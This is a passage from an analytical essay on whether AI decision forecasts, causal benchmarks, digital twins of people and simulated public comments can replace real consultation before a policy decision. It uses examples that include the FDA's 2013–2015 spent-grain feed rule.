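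1. Someone specific is deciding. If a committee decides, the forecaster starts thinking about what would have to happen for its members to agree.
2. The decision-maker supplies the context, because a forecaster without it can often add little.
3. The decision is soon. Otherwise the forecaster must also predict how the world will change before anyone decides.
4. The decision is hard to undo. If it is easy to undo, a "no" this month may only mean a "yes" next month.

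FutureSearch says it arrived at these conditions by looking at failures rather than from theory, but the toy model suggests why they could work. The conditional forecast went wrong because the forecaster didn't know whether there would be a shock and used the law as a clue. A senator voting tomorrow knows whether there has been one and can tell the forecaster. Once the forecaster knows there has been no shock, it gives the useless law 5% whichever way the senator votes. The second and third conditions therefore remove much of the guesswork, provided the decision-maker mentions what matters. A donor with private doubts about a charity might not mention them, and the forecaster could then take a small donation as a sign that something is wrong.

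The pause law fails at least the first condition, because no single person can pass it. FutureSearch admits this in a parenthesis, "We didn't fix this example." The method is meant for narrower choices. FutureSearch's product documentation page *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs users to conditional forecasts for events they don't control and to decision forecasts for those they do. But FutureSearch also lists a case study on which replacement chief executive would maximise a company's share price. A board normally makes that choice, and it may know things about the candidates that investors can only infer from the appointment.

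### The evidence for decision forecasts

FutureSearch sells this service, and the evidence it offers is thin. Its paper *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* applied the method to 18 projects, nearly all in AI safety, at three funding levels each. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. Each estimated the probability that, by the end of 2028, some outside body would take a costly public action that relied on the project's work. For the campaign group ControlAI, this meant at least 250 members of certain parliaments signing its public statements. The forecast was 39% if the donor gave nothing, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million.

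The outcomes needed to check these forecasts may not be known until the end of 2028. Even then, at most one of the three forecasts can be checked, because the donor will have given ControlAI only one of the three amounts. No outcome can directly confirm or refute the causal part of the forecast, the 31-point gain from a full grant. Over hundreds of grants, some of them awarded at random, an analyst could at least check whether forecasts of such gains were right on average.

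FutureSearch also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, on three of the projects. The agent put ControlAI's chance without the donation at 55%, against FutureSearch's 39%, partly because it took the group's own count of its supporters at face value. For GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways of proving how a model was trained, the agent gave 28%, against FutureSearch's 11%, and found favourable evidence that FutureSearch had missed. FutureSearch gave the agent the same instruction about decisions that its own forecaster used. This made the comparison of their research fair, but the test can't show whether the instruction makes forecasts more causal.

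The company is confident because its forecaster has done well on thousands of other questions. Those questions apparently involved ordinary forecasting, so the results support the 39% much better than they support the 31-point gain. FutureSearch's statement that the method seems to work as well as a great human adviser is based on its author's reading of the forecaster's reasoning.

The fourth condition is the most troubling for the substitution claim. A department that can easily restart payments could stop them in one town, see who complains, and restart them the next week. If it chose the town at random, it would have good causal evidence. No such trial is possible when a decision is hard to undo, so the decision-maker needs the forecast more and has less chance of correcting it. Waiting also tends to be most valuable for these decisions. FutureSearch recommends its method for grants partly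 because the money can't be recovered once sent. But a donor at least knows how much a mistaken grant would lose, while the harm from a mistaken national law might not be known in advance.

Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, would not let a forecast settle such a decision. At a June conference covered by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), she said she wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", and human judgement and responsibility before anyone acted. She judges the response to a disaster by the harm it avoided, for instance if 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. This is a causal measure, because it requires an estimate of how many people would have died without the response.

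### Replaying a game with one change

AI forecasters may not be good at conditional questions yet. Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected it to improve gradually. The test results are second-hand and come from old models. When he wrote, the institute was working on a better test, with results due in a few months.

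Causal forecasts are harder to test because history happens only once. Researchers can get around this in Freeciv, the strategy game from the institute's tests of growth forecasts, by reloading a saved game. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) save a game, change one thing, and let the game continue. They show a forecaster a report on the original game, describe the change, and ask for a prediction of what follows. They then compare the prediction with what happened in the changed game.

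In two pilots, Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast the changed game more accurately when they knew about the change. A control test with Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. A dummy condition hardly affected the model's Brier score (0.165 with it, 0.169 without), but the real switch to a republic raised the score to 0.360, which is much worse. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the content of the change and not just to the word "if". They present the pilots as demonstrations of the method.

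*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, followed in October 2026. It used 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven kinds of change, such as destroying a city or making a civilisation more aggressive. The researchers ran each saved game unchanged, ran it unchanged again to check that the replay worked, then ran it with the change and with a trivial or irrelevant change as a placebo. They compared a model's predicted effect with the difference between the changed and unchanged games.

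The main score is 1 for predicting every effect exactly and 0 for always predicting no effect. If a change leaves a civilisation with 10 fewer soldiers and the model predicts 25 fewer, the error of 15 is larger than the effect, and the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, so on this measure a minister would have done better to assume that the change would do nothing. The lowest score was −0.65 and the highest was −0.08, for Claude Opus 5.

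Opus 5 predicted the right direction of the effect 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the other models did somewhat worse, but still better than chance. The models had trouble predicting the size of the effect, in large part because they overreacted. They revised their forecasts about as much after a placebo change as after a real one. Even when they had the direction right, between 17% and 35% of their predictions were more than twice the true effect. This matters for any plan with both harms and benefits, because the decision usually depends on which is larger.

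Models that were good at ordinary forecasting were not always good at predicting the effects of a decision. GLM-5.3 made the best forecasts of future quantities but predicted the direction of effects correctly only 57% of the time. Li and colleagues also let four models advise an AI player. Advice from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to help more than advice from Kimi K3, which was the better ordinary forecaster, although four advisers are too few to establish a pattern. In one game, the player mistook a conditional probability of losing cities for a certainty. Opus 5 corrected the mistake and had the player spend its remaining gold on a fortified defender, which saved two cities.

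One result is more encouraging for the substitution claim. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own, but +0.13 with extra tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other worlds. This is a big improvement, because chance differences between replays limit even a perfect forecaster to about +0.39. Good background knowledge evidently helps a lot, as FutureSearch's second condition assumes. But nobody has a comparable manual for pauses in AI training, drawn from hundreds of earlier cases.

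In another October benchmark, *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), models forecast the effect of a change better when they had a record of similar changes. The benchmark used simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each model received a record of a system that had been adjusted several times, then forecast the result of one more adjustment. The score was the percentage improvement over a forecast that repeated the last known value. The models scored between 48% and 85% when the new adjustment repeated an old one, and between −7% and 50% when it went beyond anything in the record.

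A longer record improved the forecasts, especially for new kinds of adjustment, which were harder to forecast when several things changed at once. The test was also easier than most real decisions, because pushing a setting further in one direction never reversed its effect. A modest rise in a tax that has changed ten times before resembles the easier version of this test, while a first-ever pause in frontier training resembles the harder one, because there are no earlier pauses to learn from.

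Neither October benchmark tests the mistake in the pause-law example. The models were told that someone had made the change from outside, so they had no reason to treat it as evidence of hidden circumstances. A direct test would ask how a civilisation will do if it becomes a republic, and how the same civilisation will do if someone edits the saved game to make it one. Lee and colleagues explain how to score the first kind of question with a large collection of unedited games, but they had not yet released that part of the benchmark.

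### Reactions to the plan and to the forecast

The effect of a decision also depends on how other people respond to it. FutureSearch instructs the forecaster not to assume that everyone else will carry on as before. A large donation can attract other donors if it is public, but an anonymous one sends them no signal. If the donor gives nothing, others may fill the gap. The forecaster therefore can't give a single number for the donation's effect until the donor has said how public it will be and which reactions should count.

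A pause law would give people far more to react to. AI companies might rush to start training before the law took effect, or move the work abroad. A foreign government might speed up its own projects or agree to a pause of its own. In the toy model, a law that cuts the risk by a quarter would do more harm than good if such reactions raised the remaining risk by more than a third. The Freeciv tests provide little evidence about such reactions, because the other civilisations follow fixed, built-in policies.

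Publishing the forecast can change the outcome too. Suppose the minister's department would stop 4,000 payments if nobody had any warning. It publishes that figure, and people hurry to correct their addresses, at a rate of one household for every two payments in the forecast. Only 2,000 payments stop. The forecast was wrong by half, although it did a lot of good. To be right, the department would have to publish a number n that allows for its own effect:

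n = 4,000 − n/2,

which gives about 2,667. But to work this out beforehand, it would need to know how people respond to such forecasts, and the best evidence about that comes from watching them respond.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if published. Suppose a campaign has a 70% chance of success if other donors join in and a 30% chance if they don't, and that they join only if a trusted forecaster puts the chance above 50%. Publishing 70% would bring the donors in and publishing 30% would keep them away, so either forecast would be accurate. The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them, so in practice whoever picks the number decides whether the other donors contribute.

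The decision-maker also reacts to the forecast, which makes the forecast harder to check. In a discussion under *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal*, one commenter considers a market that stands at 10% when a trader believes the right figure is 5%. If the plan will go ahead only at a much higher price, the trader expects it to be dropped and all bets to be cancelled, and so has no reason to correct the price. An AI forecaster doesn't bet, so it avoids this problem. But if a government drops every plan with a bad forecast, it will see results only for plans with good forecasts. The forecaster's record will then eventually show whether it was too optimistic, but not whether it wrongly stopped good plans.

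## Digital twins as stand-ins for the people affected

A department that wants to know what claimants think of a plan usually has to ask them and wait for replies, which can take months. If an AI system could predict each person's reply, the minister could consult thousands of claimants in an afternoon, before the order stopped any payments.

A digital twin is a language model meant to stand in for one real person. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), every twin is lossy by design, since no set of answers captures a whole person, and it only has to be close enough to be useful. How close depends on the use. A company choosing between two cereal boxes can tolerate more error than a minister who needs to know whether an order will make anyone homeless.

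### How researchers build a twin

To make a digital twin, researchers usually give a general-purpose model a long text about a person, add a new question, and instruct the model to answer as that person would. They don't usually train a new model for each person. Most of the work is collecting the text.

One way to build a digital twin is to interview the person it will stand in for. Park, Zou and colleagues (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on current issues, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later to show how consistent their answers and choices were.

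The other way to build a twin is to use surveys alone. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, paid 2,058 Americans $37 each to answer about 500 questions over four sessions. The questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and risk, and classic experiments on human bias. Each twin's prompt contains the questions and one person's answers, except for some answers the researchers held back to test the twin. The last session asked those questions again.

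Both methods take up real people's time only once, when the twins are built, and that can happen before a plan exists. A department could then try any number of plans on its panel of twins without waiting for people to respond to each one. This makes twins attractive as support for the substitution claim.

### What 85% and 88% mean

The first results were encouraging. Toubia and colleagues report that the interview-based twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. By the same measure, the Twin-2K-500 twins reached 88% on questions that had been held back from them.

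These figures are the twin's accuracy divided by the person's consistency when answering the same questions twice. Researchers adjust for consistency because people change their minds, misread questions or never had a firm view, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to predict someone's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do. In Twin-2K-500, the twins' accuracy was 71.7% and people's consistency was 81.7%, which gives about 88%.

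The twins' score of 88% means that they covered a little over half of the distance between random guessing and a person's own consistency. Random guessing had an accuracy of 59.2% on the same questions, which would be 72% on this scale. Guessing scores this high because the accuracy measure gives credit for near misses, and on a question with few possible answers a random answer is often near.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tests a method that predicts each person will give the average of other people's answers to the question. In the paper's reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, this method reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0%. A high ratio is therefore possible without knowing anything about the individual. A planner couldn't use this method for a new question, though, because it needs real people's answers to that question.

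The interview-based twins do better in this comparison. On the General Social Survey, where only an exact match counts, always choosing the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time. Park and colleagues report 69.4% for these twins in the latest version of their study, so the twins clearly use some information about the person they represent.

### The Columbia mega-study

Both early tests relied heavily on well-known surveys and experiments, which the language models may have encountered in training. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) therefore invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 studies, many with new questions and methods. Most of the 23 authors are at Columbia University, and some had built Twin-2K-500, so they had no obvious reason to want the twins to fail. They registered all 19 studies in advance and specified 164 outcomes, such as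 how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. 1,784 people took part, and each person's twin received the same questions.

The researchers also tested the model with less information about each person. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

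| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, the twins were off by about 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the same model with no information about the person. Adding hundreds of personal answers to basic facts such as age, income and political party made no statistically clear difference to accuracy. It raised the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones to about 0.20, but Peng and colleagues point out that this is only about as strong as the link between height and intelligence.

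Accuracy can be high when correlation is low. In an invented example, five claimants rate how much trouble a stopped payment would cause them, from 1 (none) to 7 (disaster).

| | Claimant 1 | Claimant 2 | Claimant 3 | Claimant 4 | Claimant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Twin's answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The twins are off by 1.2 points on average, a fifth of the six-point range, so their accuracy is 0.80. The correlation is exactly zero. Most people gave middling answers and so did the twins, which is enough for a good accuracy score. But the twins' answers give no hint that the fifth claimant is in a different position from everyone else. (Writing down 3 for all five would have scored 0.83.)

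Twins can also be useful when their answers are off, as long as they rank people correctly. Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins answer 3 and 5, both are off by a point but still show correctly who feels less in control. On one real outcome of this kind, full twins raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but barely changed accuracy. A department with money for only fifty phone calls could use such a ranking to decide whom to call first.

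### Five ways in which twins differ from people

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and found five.

1. Twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the real people.
2. Twins fit stereotypes. Their answers were closest of all to those that the model gave when it had only demographic facts.
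3. Some people get worse twins than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
4. Twins lean towards certain opinions. They were more likely than their human counterparts to give answers that trusted other people and favoured regulation of fees. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising.
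5. Twins are too rational and too well informed. They gave near-perfect answers to factual questions and tended to choose the option that a textbook would recommend.

Several of these would cause trouble for the minister. People who depend on government payments are likely to have below-average incomes, so their twins are likely to be less accurate than average. If the department tested a warning letter on them, the twins might all appear to understand the rules about changing an address, when many real claimants had never heard of those rules. If it planned to match the addresses by algorithm, the twins it consulted would be biased in favour of algorithms.

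The twins' excess knowledge also makes it hard to tell how well they would handle something new. In a classic published experiment, most people stick with whichever option they get by default, and the twins reproduced this strongly. They didn't reproduce it at all in a new experiment on the same tendency, probably because the model had learned about the classic experiment in training. A minister's new order is much more like the new experiment, since the model wouldn't have seen it in training either.

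### Predicting the average reaction

For many decisions the average reaction is enough, and AI has had some success at predicting it. Ahn and colleagues calculated that, across 133 questions from the mega-study, the twins' average answers correlated at 0.77 with people's average answers. So the twins were fairly good at predicting which questions would get high answers, though they were bad at predicting which people would give them.

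Predicting differences between groups may not require twins. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual records. On the kinds of opinion survey it was trained on, the system got the direction of the difference between groups right 84.3% of the time. That could be enough for a government to learn that pensioners will probably dislike a plan more than students will.

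The size of the average reaction is harder to predict. In the mega-study, the twins' average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. Peng and colleagues note that asking ten randomly chosen people would give an estimate about as good. The twins may be accurate enough for a quick look at a minor question, though surveying ten people is a reasonable alternative.

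The twins' average answer is sometimes badly wrong. Toubia and colleagues asked participants to imagine a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins' answers were refusals. About 45% of people also supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins' answers opposed them. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the vaccine question with five other models and also got low refusal rates, between 0.2% and 9.4%. A health ministry that relied on these twins to predict opposition to such a vaccine would be unprepared for how many people refused it.

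### Finding the person with the unusual objection

The most useful objection to a plan often comes from someone atypical. The minister's order looks harmless to most claimants because they haven't moved recently. The clerk's remark about students was valuable because it concerned people unlike them. The mega-study didn't test whether twins could find such objections, but its results give reasons to doubt that they could.

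One reason is that twins vary too little. Ahn and colleagues calculated that the typical spread of the twins' answers in the mega-study was only 63% of the spread of people's answers. Suppose 10,000 people rate how strongly they object to a plan, and their ratings follow a bell curve. About 230 of them, the strong objectors, will be more than two standard deviations above the average. If the twins have the right average but only 63% of the spread, about 8 will pass the same mark. The narrower spread hardly matters to someone who wants the average, but it removes more than 95% of the strong objectors.

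A twin also can't pass on a fact that is missing from both its text and the model's general knowledge. Even without a twin, a language model asked to criticise the order might well mention students who move for the term, because that is common knowledge. But suppose one council renumbered a street in March and never told the tax office, so that every address on the street will fail the check. The residents know about the renumbering, but a model can't point this out unless someone has written it down where the model can find it.

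The panel might not include any of those residents either. If the street has 200 of a million claimants, a random panel of 2,058 people has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. Even if it does, her twin won't have the fact if she gave her interview in January. In a real consultation, the department doesn't need to select her, because she has a reason to come forward. Her objection can also do more than inform the minister, as the next case shows.

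An interview might contain enough for the model to work out an objection that the person interviewed never stated. Park and colleagues give the example of a participant who mentions being enrolled in school, from which the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. It could presumably also infer that a student's address changes in October. But most of the tests asked for a choice among set answers, and a department that already knows which answers to offer has done much of the work of finding objections. Zhang and Ma also compared free writing by twins and people. Twins with detailed personal information came closer to the general content of what people wrote, but still differed in wording and individual detail.

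Twins may also fail to capture how current events change people's reactions. Zhang and Ma gave twins the date and a description of events at various stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. The models usually recognised the events, but the extra information didn't consistently improve their predictions. A claimant whose rent has just gone up may react to the minister's order quite differently from how she would have in spring. Giving her twin information about the housing market probably wouldn't capture that difference.

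### Using twins to survey fewer people

A more modest proposal is to keep real respondents but use fewer of them. If a survey needed 1,000 people and reached only 900, perhaps twins could stand in for the last hundred so the department could stop waiting for their replies. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, using twelve experiments from Twin-2K-500.

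They didn't count the twins' answers as if they came from people, because any bias would then go straight into the result. Instead they used a method that keeps real answers as the basis and lets the twins' answers reduce the uncertainty. It works only if twins help to predict which people will answer above or below the average for their group. If ρ is the correlation between these individual differences in people and in their twins, then even with unlimited twins the most that the method can save is

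share of respondents saved = ρ².

The highest correlation (ρ) in any experiment was 0.26, so the saving could be at most about 7%, which isn't enough to replace a missing 10%. The typical correlation was 0.028, which saves less than 0.1%. Wang and colleagues simulated a 10% shortfall 500 times for each experiment, and the twins never made up for it.

In one experiment, the twins looked very good by the usual standard. People take more risks when the same options are described as losses rather than gains, and the twins reproduced this average effect at roughly the right strength. But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins contained practically no information about which people were responsible for the effect. In the experiment with the best correlation, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

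Answers from real people can correct a biased average. In a second test, on how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, Wang and colleagues used up to 500 people's answers to adjust the predictions of six models. As the number of answers increased, the predictions of five models moved much closer to the human results. This is a sensible use of AI, but the department still has to wait for real people to respond, and the correction can't add knowledge about individuals that the predictions lack. The researchers think weak twins can still help with exploratory work, such as trying out survey questions before real people see them.

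### Better models and richer information

Defenders of twins reply that these are early results and that both models and personal data are improving. The evidence so far is mixed.

Newer models haven't consistently done better. Peng and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 gave the best overall results, with a correlation of 0.232. In the test on Democrats and Republicans, the newer model in each of three families came closer to the human averages, but in one family it was slightly worse at telling individuals apart. Richer descriptions didn't consistently help either. Compared with a short list of facts, a summary of each person's wider survey record made GPT-5.4's averages slightly better and Qwen3.8's worse.

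Ahn and colleagues offer an explanation. They divide a person's answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + general tendency + view on this particular question + noise.

In Twin-2K-500, views on the particular question account for 54.8% of the differences between people's answers to it. Noise, meaning whatever changes when the same person answers again, accounts for 38.8%, and a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people to everything accounts for 6.4%. So people do have stable views, but most of them are specific. For example, someone may like jazz and dislike cilantro, and a long personality test won't reveal either.

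The twins captured only about a tenth of these specific views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%, so the views are predictable from the right information. The twins captured more, roughly a quarter, on ten questions about support for policies. That is encouraging for a government, although the mega-study, which used different questions, found lower correlations in politics than elsewhere. Ahn and colleagues examined two cases of further training on human answers, and the twins got worse in both. In one case, the twins' answers came to vary almost as much as people's, but the added variation largely didn't match how people differed.

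The best reply comes from the interview study, which Park and colleagues have rerun with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026. Twins built from both interviews and surveys matched people's General Social Survey answers 72.8% of the time, about 92% of the rate at which people matched their own answers two weeks later (79.5%). These twins agreed with their own person more often than with a generic simulation, the reverse of the mega-study's result. The spread of their answers was 87% of the human spread, compared with 70% for twins given only demographic facts. Gaps in accuracy by education and income also shrank.

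This is progress on at least three of the five distortions, but the extra information did not reduce the twins' excessive rationality. In games with real money, no twin that relied on a person's own description predicted choices better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The interviews helped to predict people's opinions much more than their behaviour, and a minister needs to know about both.

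An open-weight model did better still, with 75.2%, after training on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. For a new plan, somebody would first have to collect such answers, which would take some of the time the simulation was meant to save. Several authors have a stake in companies that sell simulations of people. They nonetheless write that their findings don't establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones.

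No one seems to have put the mega-study's questions to twins built from two-hour interviews and a model as recent as Opus 5.5. That would be the obvious next test, because the General Social Survey covers much of the same ground as a life-story interview. By Park and colleagues' count, the interviews directly stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. An interview recorded before anyone had thought of the minister's order would probably contain less about the order than these interviews did about the survey questions.

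## Real objections in a comment period: the spent-grain rule

American federal agencies usually have to ask for real objections, no matter how well they could predict them. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) outlines the procedure, called notice and comment. An agency must publish its proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone the rule would affect, and consider them before making the rule final. Courts can then review whether the agency ignored the comments. The process can take years, and a rule on animal feed shows what an agency may gain from it.

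### How a feed rule reached the breweries

Brewing beer leaves behind a lot of wet grain, known as spent grain. According to MPR News' *Going against the grain* (2014), brewers have passed it on to local farmers for centuries, free or at a discount, as animal feed. On 29 October 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that any facility producing animal feed should have a written plan to identify and minimise contamination. The proposal covered breweries that gave their grain to farmers.

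The public had 120 days to comment and could attend three public meetings (Faegre Drinker, 2013). The FDA later extended the deadline to March 2014. Brewers argued that the rule would make it too expensive to keep supplying farmers and would not make the feed any safer (Alcoholic Beverages Law Blog, 2014). Groups representing malting barley and milk producers backed the brewers, filing comments alongside the Beer Institute (The Hagstrom Report, *Brewers ‘cautiously optimistic’ on FDA spent-grains rule as Hamburg indicates support*, 2014). Individual farmers also wrote in, and members of Congress took up the issue (Brewers Association, *FDA Spent Grain Update*, 2014).

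In April the FDA admitted that its wording had caused confusion and promised to revise it, FeedNavigator reported in *FDA admits language used in FSMA feed rule muddied the waters* (2014). According to the Texas Farm Bureau, the agency said it had never intended to make food companies write separate safety plans for their by-products, and that spent grain posed little danger as long as things like glass or motor oil were kept out of it.

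The revised proposal came out on 29 September 2014, eleven months after the first. In *Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Hazard Analysis and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2014), the FDA said that public comments had led to "significant changes in our current thinking". A brewery that already followed the safety rules for human food would need to take only a few precautions with its spent grain, such as keeping it apart from garbage. The Brewers Association, still unhappy, listed some remaining duties, including records, labels on containers and inspections of storage, and objected in its *FDA FSMA Supplemental Comment* that the FDA was turning a largely informal practice at more than 3,000 breweries into a federally regulated one.

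The final rule followed on 17 September 2015, almost 23 months after the first proposal. It included requirements specifically for by-products of human food, which the FDA later explained in guidance. FDA's *Final Rule for Preventive Controls for Animal Food* (2015) reports more than 2,400 comments on the original proposal and more than 140 on the revision. Those comments were on the whole feed rule, and many probably had nothing to do with brewing.

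The cost estimates also cover the whole rule, so they don't show how much the brewers' objection saved. The FDA estimated the domestic cost at $65 million a year for the original proposal and $69 million for the revised one. The revised estimate was higher because it included possible new requirements such as product testing. Including foreign facilities, the revised proposal's cost was $93 million a year. The agency lacked the data to estimate the benefits.

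### The mistake was visible from the start

The problem took far less than 23 months to find. A few days before the FDA published its first proposal, the National Law Review (2013) pointed out that the proposal would cover breweries and distilleries that sold spent grain to farmers. Craft Brewing Business warned its readers soon after the proposal appeared. Finding the problem required only reading the text and asking which businesses it covered. An AI system could probably do that in minutes, and it could do the same for every other industry.

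This is good evidence for the substitution claim. If the FDA had caught the mistake in October 2013, its first proposal could have treated spent grain as the second one did. The agency might not have saved the full eleven months, since the revision changed many other things, but commenters could have focused on those instead.

Earlier consultation with real people had not kept the mistake affecting brewers out of the first proposal. FDA's *Final Rule on Preventive Controls for Animal Food* (2015) describes outreach that began before that proposal and included hundreds of meetings, webinars and other contacts with the public.

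A lawyer could tell from the text that the rule covered breweries, but not whether brewers would stop supplying farmers. That depended on what each brewery would have to change and what else it could do with the grain. The brewers knew much more about this than the FDA did, though they had a reason to exaggerate.

### A fair test of simulated comments

A current model asked to comment on the 2013 proposal might well mention spent grain. But its training data may have included accounts of the dispute, in which case it would be recalling the objection rather than predicting it. A fair test needs rules whose comments can't have been in the model's training data.

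1. Choose proposals published after the model's training data ends, and cut off its access to the web.
2. Have the model write down the objections it expects, who will make them and how strongly, and store its answer before any real comments are public.
3. After the comment period, have people match the predicted objections with the real ones.
4. When the final rule comes out, check how many of the objections that changed it were on the model's list.

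The last step is the most useful and the slowest. For the feed rule, it would have meant waiting until September 2015.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test that resembles steps 2 and 3 but uses past rules. The test covered 558 rulemakings from 2016 to 2026, in which people had made 43,371 distinct claims about particular requirements. Five models read the proposed requirements and predicted what commenters would say about them. Another model then judged whether each prediction made the same point as a real claim.

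With a plain instruction, between 18% and 30% of the models' claims matched something a real person had said. Most of the rest were about the right topic but made a point that nobody had made. The share of real claims the models found matters more, because an agency can ignore a useless objection, but missing a good one could do more harm. That share was 27% to 40%. When GPT-5 also wrote as seven kinds of commenter, including a company, a labour union and a private individual, it found 60%. It wrote about 166 claims per rulemaking, which an official could read in an afternoon, and about a fifth of them matched real ones.

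The 60% figure is an average that weights every rulemaking equally. Half of the rulemakings drew 48 claims or fewer, and one drew 12,857, so the average is weak evidence of how well the models do on the most controversial rules. The models may also have seen some of the real comments in training, which would inflate their scores. But GPT-5 dates from 2025 and ran at a low reasoning setting, so a newer model might do better. The scoring also gave no credit for good objections that no commenter had raised.

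The kinds of comment differed more than one would expect from the overall scores. Spangher and colleagues compared the claims made by GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, with those made by real people.

| Kind of claim | GPT-5-mini | Real commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Argues about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
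| Argues from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argues from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A department that tested its order this way might get a long list of sensible amendments and very little sign that people wanted it to drop the order. Almost none of the feedback would draw on people's experience. Better information seems to help, since GPT-5's share of matching claims rose from 18% to 25% when it could use facts from comments on other rules. But earlier comments couldn't supply a fact that nobody had recorded, such as the renumbering of a street.

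### Facts, feelings and power

The FDA learned from the brewers' objection what the rule would do and how strongly people felt about it. The objection also put pressure on the agency, because it came from people who could cause trouble if they were ignored. A prediction can reproduce the facts about the rule much more easily than it can reproduce that pressure.

Comments that point out facts are the easiest kind for AI to predict. In one example from Spangher and colleagues, the aviation regulator proposed restricting some airspace, and a commenter pointed out that the restriction would be active for fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule limited it to 36 days. A model could have produced the same comment if it had access to a document containing the figure.

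Comments are not the main reason that rules change, either. Fan and Yao compared proposed and final rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that most of the requirements the agency revised had attracted no comments, so those changes must have had other causes, perhaps second thoughts among the staff. Requirements with at least five commenters changed 69% of the time, against 51.5% for the others. But within any single rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to show that the comments were responsible.

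A good enough model could also predict how strongly people feel, but current models don't seem to do this well. GPT-5-mini made about 46 claims per rulemaking, almost regardless of how much the public had said. The FDA, by contrast, could see that brewers, dairy producers and members of Congress all cared enough to act, partly because writing a comment takes some effort.

Real comments are also a crude measure of public opinion. In 2017 the Interior Department received about 98,000 nearly identical comments from one campaign about national monuments. A proposal on internet regulation that year drew about 25 million comments, including automated and fraudulent ones. A survey of randomly chosen people would probably measure public opinion better than form letters or a simulation.

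Brewers who object to a rule have power as well as information. They can go to court, call a member of Congress or stop giving away the grain. If a model predicts a lawsuit, a cautious agency may change its rule to avoid one. The prediction can then have some of the same effects as the brewers' power, but only while they still have that power. When the minister's order stops payments the same afternoon, a claimant may win her case months after she has lost her flat. The minister therefore has much less to fear from her lawsuit, even if a model predicts it.

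A simulated comment has no legal force of its own. Courts have interpreted the law as requiring agencies to answer significant comments, but nobody can sue an agency for failing to answer a simulated one. Real brewers could also negotiate with the FDA. In April 2014 the Beer Institute's spokesman told The Hagstrom Report that these conversations had left the institute cautiously optimistic.

Fan and Yao cite an earlier study of comments on major financial rules, in which most comments provided information and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. The study may have missed unspoken threats, since a company's lawyers may not need to mention a lawsuit that everyone knows they could bring. Still, it suggests that the typical comment would be easier for a model to imitate than the brewers' campaign.

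The right to sue can also make an agency act faster. Faegre Drinker (2015) notes that the FDA's final rule met a court-ordered deadline, after the Center for Food Safety sued in 2012 over "unreasonable delay". Congress had passed the food safety law behind the rule to prevent contamination, so every extra month of consultation could have harmed people and animals.

### Being heard

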